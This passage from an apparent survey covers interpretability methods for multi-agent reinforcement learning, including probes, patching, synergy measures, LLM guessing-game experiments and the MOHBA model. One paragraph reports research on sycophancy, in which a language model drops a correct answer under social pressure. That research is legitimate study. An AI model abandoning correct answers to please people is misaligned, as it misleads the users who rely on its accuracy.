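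Activation patching tests whether the network uses such information. A researcher runs agent 1 twice from the same position, first with its partner in A and then with its partner in B, and copies one layer's activations from the first run into the second. If agent 1 then acts as if its partner were in A, its action depends on that layer's information about the partner. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, holds that a feature is scientifically useful only when its interpretation comes with a causal test of this kind.

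Distillation replaces the network with something simpler, such as a small decision tree that imitates it. For agent 1, the tree might be "if my partner is in A, go to B; otherwise, go to A". Poupart and colleagues cite MAVIPER, a 2022 method that produces decision trees for multi-agent policies, but warn that distillation takes a lot of computation. In *Towards Interpretable Policies in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Crespi, Custode and Iacca (2022) evolved readable policies directly, without a network, and each agent learned independently. The agents coordinated well enough to solve a simulated battle, but Crespi and colleagues still consider the interactions across a team a special obstacle to interpreting its members' policies.

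Poupart and colleagues group the problems that such tools might help with by whether they concern a single agent, several agents or the training process. Their paper is a call to action and reports no experiments, so it matters which parts other researchers had already done. The table gives some of the paper's examples.

| Problem | Type | Earlier work they cite | What they propose |
|---|---|---|---|
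| Finding learned biases | Single agent | Attribution combined with clustering, which partly automates the search | Compare what different agents respond to |
| Breaking down decisions | Single agent | Recovering the algorithm a network uses for addition | Isolate the part of a shared network that chooses actions |
| Identifying teams | Several agents | Using internal representations to decide which agents should share weights | Let the groups change during training |
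| Coordinating swarms | Several agents | Steering one maze-solving agent towards different goals | Make the members of a swarm more cooperative |
| Following learning | Training process | Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts | Monitor each agent for abilities that appear or disappear |

Much of the earlier work concerns a single network, so how well the approach works in teams is still partly a guess. Poupart and colleagues also concede that post-hoc methods can create illusions of understanding and often have limited predictive power.

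Researchers have since begun some of this work on language models. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) examines sycophancy in multi-agent settings, where a model drops a correct answer under pressure. It applies probes, sparse autoencoders and patching to the model under pressure. For example, the researchers copy layer 16 activations from a run without pressure into a run with it. If the probability of the correct answer recovers, the pressure had already disrupted the model's activations by that layer.

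*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows how hard it can be to get useful explanations this way. The researchers trained a large language model to play Diplomacy, then gave its game records to a smaller model and applied sparse autoencoders to the smaller model's activations rather than the agent's own. The features therefore describe what the agent wrote, which may differ from what it computed. To test a feature, the researchers asked AI judges which of two passages came from later in training, with and without a description of the feature. Descriptions of single features improved the judges' answers in 9 of 20 cases, and descriptions of grouped features did so in 26 of 29. One group captured the agent's habit of dividing the map into "your area" and "my area".

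People benefited much less. After two user studies, the researchers concluded that even features that seem interesting may be "worse than useless" to humans. Some features were useful, though, and adding findings to an untrained agent's instructions raised its score by 14.2%.

### What one capture-the-flag agent knew about its teammate

An earlier DeepMind study did examine the agent's own network. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in teams of two. Each agent saw only the pixels of its first-person view, and the maps were random. *Science* published the study the next year, as the team announced in *Capture the Flag* (2019).

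The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each at five moments between 20 frames earlier and 20 frames later, which gave 200 facts. They fitted a linear probe for each fact, using 4.5 million game situations, and tested the probes on held-out games. They measured each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the probe scores a random moment when the fact is true higher than a random moment when it is false. Guessing gives 50%. For "both flags are stray", meaning both teams' flags had been dropped away from their bases, the probe reached 91%, compared with 70% for a probe of a simpler agent trained by self-play.

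The agent came to represent facts about teammates later in training than facts about bases and picking up the flag. After 45,000 games, information about whether the agent's teammate was holding the flag was spread across many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron was active if and only if the teammate was holding the flag. A neuron counted as distinctly selective if it predicted a fact correctly on more than 97% of the steps in 100 games.

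This 97% is not comparable with the 91% for stray flags. If the teammate carried the flag on one step in ten, always answering "no" would be right 90% of the time. Each player can also see its flag status on screen, so an agent could learn some of these facts from the display without watching other players. The researchers' attribution analysis gives some reason to suspect this. A neuron that tracked whether an opponent held the flag was sensitive to the opponent at first, but to the on-screen information once the opponent had lost the flag.

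Still, the study shows that one agent's activations can contain much information about the rest of the game, including its teammate, although nobody trained the agent to represent it. The probes do not show which information the agent used. Jaderberg and colleagues had to watch two agents together to find out whether they coordinated. In a version of the game without opponents, two copies of the full agent captured 37 flags per match on average, while two copies without the slower of the agent's two memory systems captured 23.

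### When the co-players change

An explanation of one policy may hold only for the co-players it was tested with. Suppose that agent 1 goes to B when its partner is in A and goes to A otherwise. To measure how much the partner's position matters, a researcher replaces this input with "not in A" and counts how often agent 1's choice changes. The choice changes on 90% of steps if the partner spends 90% of its time in A, but on only 10% if the partner spends 10% of its time there, even though agent 1's policy is the same in both cases.

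The reason is that the score is an average over the observations $o$ that come up in play:

$$I(\pi^1, \pi^2) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim (\pi^1, \pi^2)}\left[ d(o) \right]$$

Here $d(o)$ is 1 if replacing the input changes agent 1's choice and 0 otherwise. Agent 1's policy alone determines $d$, but both policies determine how often each observation occurs.

Lone agents also have a version of this problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* says that patching and similar tests show what matters "on a specified distribution", meaning a particular range of inputs. But in a team, that range can shift whenever somebody replaces or retrains a partner. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for selective neurons only in games against one type of built-in opponent, set to the middle of five skill levels. Their agents also had weaknesses that unusual opponents could find. Two professional games testers spent six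 hours practising on one fixed map, learned which routes the agents preferred, and then won consistently by avoiding those routes. On random maps, the testers won only 25% of games.

An individualist can reply that a trained policy is a fixed function of the agent's observation history. Co-players affect the agent only through that history, so an explanation that covered enough histories would hold for any co-player. The researcher can construct these histories without a co-player. If agent 1's partner always goes to A, records of play fit both "always go to B" and "go to B when my partner is in A". The researcher can tell which rule agent 1 follows by feeding its network an observation with the partner elsewhere.

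This reply works well in the region game, which has few relevant observations. It is less convincing in Hanabi, where a partner from another training run can give hints in situations that the agent never met in training. There are far too many possible histories to check, so a researcher can only report which co-players an explanation covers and repeat the tests in cross-play. The explanation is then more limited, but it is still about one agent and not the group. The reply also applies only after training. To explain why an agent learned to settle in B, a researcher has to mention that its partner was already reliable in A.

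### Which individual?

Agents in the same team often share one set of weights, as the hide-and-seek agents did. "The individual" could then mean the shared weights, or one running copy with its own observations and memory, or a role such as defender.

Suppose two copies of one network play the region game, and one goes to A while the other goes to B. Their weights are identical, so if they also had the same inputs and memories and always took the most probable action, they would do the same thing. The difference must therefore come from their positions, their memories, a label giving each copy's number, or chance. The question of why this agent went to B is about the running copy, while the question of why the pair can split up at all is mostly about the weights. The distinction also matters for experiments, because editing the shared weights changes both copies, whereas patching activations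 changes only one.

*ToM2Vec* (2026) describes a training method in which an agent learns to predict its partner's hidden states. The same model plays both parts so that their internal representations match. The task makes sense only if the two copies are different individuals, because the agent has to infer its partner's state from its own point of view. Poupart and colleagues also treat the copies as separate when they suggest that sharing weights can count as a form of communication between agents.

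Even when agents have separate weights, it can be hard to track which agent is which during training. In the capture-the-flag study, an agent that did badly against another copied the other's policy, internal rewards and training settings, then went on learning separately. Agent 12 at the end of training might therefore descend from the network that began as agent 7. To explain how agent 12 acquired its skills, a researcher would have to trace that network's history, including its time as agent 7.

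The individualist can answer these points by saying which individual is meant each time. Shared weights even fit Watkins's idea of anonymous individuals with typical dispositions, because one description of the policy covers every copy. Some researchers use this to predict how whole populations behave from one agent's responses. Roles are harder for the individualist to explain. If either copy can be the defender, depending on where it starts, then "the defender" means a place in the team that different individuals can fill. In Lukes's terms, this is the most social kind of fact about an individual, so an explanation that relies on it already refers to the group.

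## The view that the group is itself what needs explaining

The main argument for explaining the group itself is that a fact about the team can stay true when the individual agents' behaviour changes, and a researcher could state that fact as a general rule. Suppose the two agents in the region game swap places, so that agent 0 now goes to B instead of agent 1. A separate account of each agent would have to change, but "the pair covers both regions" would still be true.

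### One strategy, many ways to carry it out

Philosophers call a property multiply realised if different arrangements can produce it. The reward in the region game depends on such a property, that neither agent is in C and at least one is in A. Three arrangements satisfy this condition, and each can result from different policies. In all three, the condition explains why the pair earned 48 points. If agent 1 was the one in B, saying so would be accurate but might suggest that the reward depended on which agent was there.

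Larger teams have far more possible arrangements. Ten robots can divide ten different jobs among themselves in $10! = 3{,}628{,}800$ ways. If the warehouse runs equally well under all of them, an explanation of why it runs well shouldn't depend on which one the robots happened to learn.

Individualists already accept this kind of reasoning when they explain a single agent. Many different sets of weights can produce the same policy, and a researcher who explains agent 1's move by the rule "go to B when my partner is in A" ignores those differences. If this is acceptable for a network, it is hard to see why the same reasoning would be wrong for a team.

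None of this requires a team to be anything more than its members. Christian List and Kai Spiekermann argue this about human groups in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science* (2013). They accept that social facts result from what individuals think and do, so a group cannot change unless something about its members changes. But some regularities hold however the individuals bring them about, and List and Spiekermann argue that these need a group-level explanation. If a regularity depends on how particular individuals bring it about, an individual-level explanation is the right one.

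Whether this condition holds can depend on the question being asked about the team. In the lever game, the group-level explanation "both agents pull the same lever" explains a pair's self-play score, whichever of the equal levers they chose. To explain the cross-play score, a researcher has to know which lever each agent pulls.

### Groups as something to study

In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Iyad Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying AI systems partly as biologists study animals, by observing what they do in their environments. They distinguished the behaviour of individual machines, collectives of machines, and mixed groups of machines and people. In this scheme, research on collectives supplements research on individuals.

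*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* makes the stronger claim that collective behaviour cannot be reliably inferred from individual agents. It sets four conditions for a group to count as a society. The agents must have their own objectives, make their own decisions and act under shared rules, and many of them must interact over a long time. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together would not qualify, because they have no objectives apart from the shared one. Two or three agents haggling over a price would not qualify either, because there are too few of them.

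As evidence, the paper cites experiments in which groups of unbiased agents developed collective biases. The definition adds no support, because it already requires a society's patterns to be "irreducible". The paper also holds that no existing system meets all four conditions. The argument from multiple realisation is stronger on this point, since it requires only two agents.

Engineers look at the whole system for a more practical reason, to find out why it failed. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, consider systems in which several language-model agents plan, use tools and pass results to one another. An investigator might have a map of the pixels that influenced one component, a list of the words another attended to and a log of the tools a third used. These are in different units, so the investigator cannot compare them to decide which component was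 at fault. Errors also take time to show. A mistake in perception at step $t$ might restrict the system's reasoning at $t+2$, change its choice of tool at $t+4$ and cause a visible failure only at $t+7$. If the system serves many users at once, one failure may come with thousands of component-level explanations.

Zhu and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people predict, prevent and diagnose failures, rather than by how accurately they represent a model's internals. They also suggest building test systems with deliberately planted faults to see whether a method can find them. Their position paper includes no experiments, and its example of the delayed error supports something weaker than a purely group-level explanation, because the investigator still has to know what each component did at steps $t$, $t+2$, $t+4$ and $t+7$, and how each step led to the next.

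### Information that only the group carries

Some researchers try to measure how far a team is more than a collection of agents. They use synergy, the information about an outcome that several agents carry jointly and none carries alone.

Suppose that each of two agents picks region A or B by tossing a fair coin, independently of the other. Write $X_1$ and $X_2$ for their choices, with 0 for A and 1 for B. The outcome $Y$ is whether they end up in different regions:

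| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $Y$ (different regions?) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |

This function is called exclusive or, written $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$. Mutual information measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$:

$$I(X; Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the same measure of randomness as for policies, but in bits. $Y$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so $H(Y) = 1$ bit. Learning agent 1's choice doesn't help predict whether the agents split up, so $H(Y \mid X_1) = 1$ and agent 1 provides $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. The same is true of agent 2. The two choices together determine $Y$, so they provide $1 - 0 = 1$ bit.

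Most cases are less extreme. Partial information decomposition divides what two agents reveal about an outcome into a redundant part, which either agent provides, a part unique to each agent and a synergistic part:

$$I(X_1, X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(X_1; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2; Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_2$$

In the XOR example, the last two quantities are 0. If no part can be negative, the redundant and unique parts must also be 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. If the agents instead always went to the same region and $Y$ were that region, each agent alone would provide 1 bit and so would both together, so all of that information would be redundant.

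The main difficulty is that the three equations have four unknowns, so researchers must define one part, usually redundancy, before they can calculate the others. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), Riedl and Rosas explain that there are several proposed definitions, that some of the requirements behind them contradict each other, and that none is best for every purpose. A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of $I(X_1; Y)$ and $I(X_2; Y)$.

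The definition can change the result considerably. Suppose the agents toss coins as before, but $Y$ is now whether they earn a reward, which they do unless both choose B. Then $H(Y) = 0.811$ bits. Each agent's choice alone provides 0.311 bits about $Y$, and both choices together provide all 0.811. The table compares the common definition with one under which agents that choose independently share no information.

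| Part (bits) | Redundancy is the smaller amount | Independent agents share nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.311 | 0 |
| Unique to each agent | 0 | 0.311 |
| Synergistic | 0.500 | 0.189 |

Synergy is more than twice as large in the middle column, though the agents and the game are the same. The XOR example does not have this problem because each agent alone provides nothing.

The number of parts grows so fast as agents are added that the full calculation becomes impractical at about six agents, so researchers usually calculate synergy for pairs or triplets instead. High synergy does not prove that agents are coordinating, since the two agents in the XOR example were only tossing coins.

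### Ten language models guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these ideas to groups of ten language-model agents. In each round, every agent proposes a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the ten numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they don't know one another's guesses or how many agents there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

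The task is hard for agents that all behave alike. Suppose the target is 87. If every agent guesses 8, the total is 80, which is too low, and if every agent guesses 9, the total is 90, which is too high. Agents that react to the feedback in the same way can alternate between these totals forever. The group succeeds if three agents guess 8 and seven guess 9, and there are 120 ways to choose which three.

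Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and advised agents to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and also told agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them.

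To look for structure in the groups, Riedl recorded how far each guess was from a tenth of the target and reduced this to "low" or "high". One test measured synergy in pairs. It asked how much the current guesses of two agents revealed, only when taken together, about what both would guess next. Another test used the group's error $V$, the total minus the target:

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{10} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

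A positive score means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the ten agents' separate predictions added together. The formula is strict because it subtracts redundant information once for every agent. If the group's error and each agent's guess carried the same 1 bit, the score would be $1 - 10 = -9$.

Small samples can make such measures positive by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the same data. One shuffle swapped guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the totals but removed any consistent differences between agents. Structure that disappears under this shuffle depends on which agent does what. The other shuffle rearranged short blocks of rounds to break up longer patterns, which tested whether the structure depended on how the group's behaviour unfolded over time.

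Riedl also tested whether the guesses of triplets of agents predicted the group's next error, and whether a third agent added anything to the best pair.

| Result for GPT-4.1 | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Do triplets predict the group's next error? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a third agent add to the best pair? | Slightly | No | No |

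Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they were given personas, and most consistently when they were told to think about the other agents too. Some agents' explanations for their guesses drew on their character's life, including one that cited experience corralling cattle. Riedl concludes that this third prompt turned a collection of individuals into a coordinated group with different roles and a shared aim.

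The evidence for this is mixed. On the test that uses the group's error, about 3.5% of groups had a significant result individually, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, but tests that combined all the groups found an effect with every prompt. The pairwise result depends on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two and compared the groups with simulated agents that only searched for the midpoint, only the third prompt still showed synergy ($p = 0.025$), though it had shown the least in the main analysis.

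The prompts also made no significant difference to how often the GPT-4.1 groups succeeded. Riedl therefore compared groups by their synergy and redundancy, where redundancy indicates that agents are aligned on the same goal. Neither predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better ($\beta = 0.24$, $p = 0.014$). Each increased the other's benefit to the log-odds of success by 27%. This makes sense for the guessing game, because agents that all follow the feedback in the same way get stuck at 80 and 90, while agents that merely differ have no reason to add up to 87.

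Successful groups stop early, which gives them less time to develop patterns, so Riedl used only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of groups that had finished by then. But he did not assign levels of synergy to groups at random, so something else might explain the link. An analysis of whether the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy fell just short of significance ($p = 0.053$), and all of these results come from one task.

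A smaller result supports the argument from multiple realisation. Each group with personas drew ten from a pool of 20, and Riedl found no evidence that the choice of personas, or how varied they were, affected success, synergy or redundancy. The agents seem to have needed to differ, but not in any particular way.

Riedl and Rosas want researchers to base all claims of emergence on this kind of measurement, and to call a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This would at least rule out calling a team "more than the sum of its parts" merely because it scores well. They answer the objection that simpler measures would do by saying that researchers can keep using them, but that many do not separate redundancy from synergy. They also admit that the theory does not determine what counts as a part, which outcome to use, how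 far ahead to predict or how to define redundancy. Two researchers could therefore follow the proposal and still disagree about whether the same team is emergent.

Their other examples show that synergy also occurs within a single model. They describe research on attention heads, the components of a language model that combine information from different words. Pairs of heads in the middle layers had the most synergy, and removing the synergistic heads damaged performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. If synergy were enough reason to explain a team as a whole, it would be an equally good reason to explain a single agent as a whole.

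Synergy is a reason not to study agents strictly one at a time. In the XOR example, a complete record of either agent's choices, on its own, contains no information about whether the pair splits up. But an individualist who has both records, or both policies, can work out everything about the pair.

### Describing the team's strategy directly

Another approach is to record what the team does without recording which agent does it. *Explaining Sequences of Actions in Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to four trained agents that each controlled a tank in the video game StarCraft. In the harder of two scenarios, the tanks had to defeat four enemies and travel through eight points on a map.

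The method starts from records of the agents' actions. A memory network groups similar actions and similar sequences across many games. The researchers then divide a typical game into intervals, average what happens in each one and keep only actions that at least two tanks take. Finally, they merge repeated entries. For one winning game, this reduced 254 time steps to 60 intervals and then to 26 entries, such as "east" or "attack enemy 1".

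People watched games with and without these summaries and rated how clear, useful and satisfying the explanations were. Overall agreement that they were good was 86.67% for the simpler scenario and 83.33% for the harder one. These ratings show that people liked the summaries, but not whether they understood the team better. Boggess and colleagues tested understanding by asking factual questions.

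*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a later version, allows a stronger test. It counts how many agents take each action in an interval but doesn't record which agents they are. "Two tanks go north and two go south" therefore covers six different assignments, so multiple realisation is built into the method. In a simpler scenario with a single destination, the summary reads like a battle plan. The tanks move away from the enemy, spread out north and south, retreat again and advance, then all fire at enemy 1, followed by enemies 4, 2 and 3.

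The researchers had agents carry out this plan in place of their trained policies, and then changed parts of it:

| What the tanks followed | Games won |
|---|---|
| Trained policies | 93.7% |
| Extracted plan | 93.2% |
| Plan with west and north instead of south and north when spreading out | 88.1% |
| Plan with a further change, from west to north and west, in the second retreat | 69.9% |
| Plan without spreading out | 19.8% |

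The plan performs almost as well as the policies, and the altered versions show that spreading out matters a great deal. This is causal evidence about a team-level behaviour, because spreading out requires several tanks to go in different directions.

However, the plan is a timetable that specifies what to do at each time but not in response to what. A timetable can work in this scenario because little varies from game to game. But the trained policies may be reacting to where the enemy is, in which case they would adapt to an unexpected move and the timetable would not. Wai and colleagues suggest that future work add information about the state of the game. They also asked 31 people to rate the explanations, and the median scores were between 3.8 and 4.0 out of 5.

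*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* describes a group pattern that does depend on circumstances. In a simulated chase, each prey agent lost a point when a predator touched it and received a small penalty for moving. The prey formed herds even though nothing rewarded them for staying together. They gathered along the lines where the two nearest predators are equally far away, and they followed these lines as the predators moved. This rule describes the herd without reference to any particular agent, and it still held when the researchers changed the number of agents and their speeds.

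But they found it by looking at one policy. They placed a virtual prey, invisible to the others, at every point on the map and recorded how sharply the policy would make it turn. The turning changed abruptly at the lines, because prey on either side have to turn in different directions to escape. So although the pattern is a property of the herd, the way a single agent responds to predators explains how it arises.

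### What a group description lets someone change

The individualist's best objection is that a group description can predict what a team will do without showing how to change it. An engineer who learns that a failing group has too little synergy cannot adjust synergy directly, and the measurement does not show which agent to change or how. Similarly, the StarCraft plan shows that the tanks must spread out, but if a newly trained team fails to do so, the plan does not show what is wrong with their networks.

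People can also change a group without changing any of its members. In a preliminary experiment, Riedl found that each additional agent reduced the odds of success in the guessing game by about 8%, so an operator could use fewer agents. If agents trading in a prediction market copy whoever moves first, *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* suggests that the platform could delay publishing the totals. Such changes work through the agents by giving them different information or a different task. But choosing them requires knowledge of the group's behaviour, not access to anyone's network, which matters if the agents belong to different companies.

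A group description can also save work by ruling out changes that would make no difference. If a team succeeds whichever tank goes north, retraining the tanks to swap directions would not help.

Multiple realisation becomes a disadvantage when the repair has to be made inside the agents, because the same group failure can have different causes. Riedl repeated the guessing game with other models. Most groups of agents using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, kept alternating between totals that were too high and too low, which he attributes to the model's limited ability to reason about others. Agents using Qwen3, a larger reasoning model, also failed in many games, but their written reasoning showed a different problem. They often noticed the oscillation and realised that other agents' guesses might be changing, but then reconsidered their own guess repeatedly without settling on an answer. Riedl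 made them more reliable by adding one line to the prompt, telling each agent to repeat its last guess if it had reconsidered more than once. The need for that line would not have been apparent from the group's totals, and there is little reason to expect the line to help the Llama agents.

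## The view that individual and team behaviour must be explained together

Some researchers think explanations should always connect individual and team behaviour, as Riedl did when he used individual agents' written reasoning to find out why their groups had failed. In their view, an explanation must state which individual behaviours make up a team behaviour and how a change in one would change the other.

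In the region game, suppose agent 0 is in A and agent 1 is in B. If agent 1 moves to A, the pair stops covering both regions but still earns 1 per step. If agent 0 moves to B instead, the pair earns nothing. Separate descriptions of the two agents don't show that one move matters more than the other. The team description "the pair covers both regions" doesn't show this either, because both moves end that coverage. Predicting the effect of a change requires knowing which agent is where and how the combination affects the reward.

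An individualist could work this out from the two policies and the rules of the game, but the resulting explanation would link the individual and team levels.

In 2022, researchers tried two methods of linking individual behaviour to team behaviour. One finds the link in records of play, and the other involves building agents whose internal estimates a researcher can change.

### A hidden variable for the team and one for each agent

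Omidshafiei and colleagues' Multiagent Offline Hierarchical Behavior Analyzer (MOHBA) uses only recorded states and actions, not rewards. For each recorded episode, or trajectory, it infers several latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that summarise behaviour. Each latent variable is a list of four or eight numbers. One list, $z_\omega$, summarises the agents' joint behaviour, and a separate list, $z_\alpha^i$, summarises the behaviour of each agent $i$.

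The model assumes that the joint latent comes first and makes some individual latents more likely than others. Each agent then chooses its actions from the current state and its own latent. Averaging over every possible value of the latents gives the joint policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi^i(a^i \mid s, z_\alpha^i)\, p(z_\alpha^i \mid z_\omega)\, p(z_\omega)\; dz_\alpha\, dz_\omega$$

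A joint latent can capture how the agents' behaviours depend on each other. Suppose that the pair in the region game ends up in (A,A), (A,B) and (B,A) equally often across many training runs. Each agent is then in A two-thirds of the time. A model that treated the agents separately would multiply their probabilities and predict (B,B) one time in nine, although it never happens. A joint latent with three possible values can assign a different pair of individual behaviours to each value and give (B,B) a probability of zero. It links the agents' behaviours in the same way as the shared coin toss that two independent policies would need to split up every time.

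To fit the model, the researchers look for parameters that make the recorded episodes probable. The integral is hard to calculate, so they maximise a substitute:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t,i} \log \pi_\theta^i(a_t^i \mid s_t, z_\alpha^i)\Big] - \beta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_\alpha^i \mid \tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_\alpha^i \mid z_\omega)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\|\,p_\theta(z_\omega)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

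Here $\tau$ is a recorded episode, $q_\phi$ is the model's estimate of a latent given the episode, and $p_\theta$ is its estimate before the episode. $D_{KL}$ measures how much two distributions differ, as it did for old and new policies during training.

The reconstruction term, before the minus sign, is high when the model gives a high probability to the actions each agent took. The local term, the sum over agents inside the brackets, penalises each agent's latent for differing from what the joint latent predicts. The joint term penalises the joint latent for differing from a general pattern of eight bell-shaped clusters, which encourages the model to group episodes.

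The local term ties the two levels together. Suppose an agent's latent is a single number and both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The divergence is then half the squared distance between their centres. If the distribution predicted from the joint latent is centred at 1 and the one inferred from the episode is centred at 3, the penalty is $2\beta$. The model can avoid such penalties by encoding in the joint latent whatever helps predict the individual agents.

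When $\beta$ is 1, the substitute is a lower bound on the log-probability of the recorded actions, so raising the substitute pushes that probability up. Omidshafiei and colleagues used $\beta$ values of 0.0001 and 0.01, which make the penalties much weaker and mean that the substitute is no longer strictly a bound.

### What the model found in the records

The researchers first tried the model on the three-agent hill-climbing task. They saved an episode every 200 steps in each of the 50 training runs, which gave 25,000 trajectories. In the joint latents, early episodes, in which the agents had not yet settled on a hill, formed one cluster. In another, all three agents went to the top-left hill, and in another, agents 0 and 2 went to the bottom-left hill while agent 1 went to the right. Each agent's own latents formed three main clusters, one for each hill.

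The two runs described earlier had similar returns but clearly different joint latents. The individual latents showed that the difference came from agents 0 and 2.

Using only the joint latent, a small network could also predict how far apart the agents ended up. On episodes it had not trained on, it chose the right class out of five 54% of the time, and 61% of the time when the classes were ranges of total return. Guessing would be right 20% of the time if the classes were equally common. The latent therefore contains considerable information about the team, but far from all of it.

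In the region game, the researchers collected 20,000 trajectories from another 50 runs. Each agent had learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others, which allows four combinations. The joint latents formed only three main clusters, one for each rewarded combination.

One training run from this game best shows the value of explaining individual and team behaviour together. The pair kept switching between two joint clusters. The individual latents showed that agent 0 had settled on one behaviour early and kept it, while agent 1 kept changing its preference. Since the pair switched between rewarded combinations and only agent 1 moved, agent 0 must have been in A. Both combinations earn the same reward, so the switching would barely show in the return. The joint latent alone would show that the pair was unstable, but not which agent was responsible. Agent 1's latent alone would show the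 switching, but not that it was harmless because agent 0 stayed in A.

Omidshafiei and colleagues tested whether the hierarchy helped by comparing MOHBA with two simpler models. One was a recurrent network that predicted each agent's next action and used its final memory as a summary of the episode. The other kept the joint latent but removed the individual ones.

| Measure (lower is better) | Recurrent network | Joint latent only | MOHBA |
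|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting actions, hills | 4.8 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Error in predicting actions, regions | 2.9 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Spread within clusters, hills | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Spread within clusters, regions | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

MOHBA predicted actions best, but the individual latents barely affected how well it grouped episodes. The model with only a joint latent also found the three clusters in the region game. Someone who only wants to sort teams by strategy could therefore leave out the individual latents. Some of MOHBA's advantage in predicting actions may also come from its larger total latent size, because it has a latent for each agent as well as one for the team. The researchers found separately that larger latents improved these predictions.

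They then studied simulated bodies in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In one task, agent 0 controlled the back leg of a two-legged "cheetah" and agent 1 controlled the front leg. The data came from 30 training runs and 100,000 trajectories, 93% of which earned less than half the highest return. In one example the cheetah bounced along with its body arched upwards, and in another it stayed close to the ground with its body arched down. The latents for the back leg were close together in these two examples, while those for the front leg were far apart. Video frames with the bodies lined up confirmed that the difference in movement came from the front leg.

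In a similar task, four agents each controlled one leg of an "ant". The model picked out an unusual cluster of episodes with medium returns. The researchers found that in these episodes one agent had learned a fairly good walking movement while the other three kept still.

The last test used hide-and-seek policies that OpenAI had trained and labelled by phase. Omidshafiei and colleagues took four saved versions, from running and chasing to ramp defence, and recorded 100 episodes of each with two hiders and two seekers. They shuffled the episodes and gave the model no labels. The resulting clusters corresponded well to OpenAI's labels, both for the whole group and for individual agents, though the researchers showed this with a plot rather than a score for agreement. The test is also easier than it may seem, because each label belonged to a single saved version. Any consistent difference between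 the versions could therefore have separated the clusters, even one unrelated to forts or ramps.

The clusters for fort building and ramp defence were slightly closer to each other than those for ramp use and ramp defence, although ramp use comes between them in training. This held for both the joint latents and the seekers' own latents. The researchers suggest that seekers cannot easily find the hiders in either phase, because of walls during fort building and missing ramps during ramp defence. If so, the seekers' clusters partly reflect what the hiders were doing, and nobody could interpret them by looking at the seekers alone.

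### What the independence assumption leaves out

In MOHBA, the joint latent can affect an agent's actions only through that agent's own latent:

$$\pi^i(a^i \mid s, z_\alpha^i, z_\omega) = \pi^i(a^i \mid s, z_\alpha^i)$$

Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that the model shouldn't have a team-wide signal because execution is decentralised and the agents receive no such signal while they act. This seems reasonable for the teams they studied, whose agents also trained separately.

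It would be wrong for some other teams. Suppose that a central controller tosses a coin at every step to decide which agent goes to which of two opposite regions. MOHBA's latents stay the same for a whole episode, so they can't represent 50 separate tosses. At best, the model would treat each agent's choice at each step as random and predict that the agents go to the same region half the time. Agents that exchange messages would cause a similar problem if the messages were missing from the recorded states.

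The order in which the model generates its variables is also easy to over-interpret. The researchers describe the joint latent as informing each agent how to behave so that the team achieves the joint behaviour. But the agents contain no joint latent. By the rules of probability, the same model could start with the individual latents and derive the joint one from them:

$$p(z_\alpha \mid z_\omega)\, p(z_\omega) = p(z_\omega \mid z_\alpha)\, p(z_\alpha)$$

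An individualist would prefer that order, but the records cannot settle the matter because they show only which individual behaviours accompany which team behaviour, not what causes what.

The records can also make the agents seem to respond to each other when they don't. In the example with three equally common combinations, knowing where agent 1 goes gives about 0.25 bits of information about where agent 0 goes. Yet in any one run, each agent might go to its usual region whatever its partner does. The link between their choices would then come entirely from training, which would have eliminated pairs in which both agents went to B.

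### Policies that have to estimate named facts

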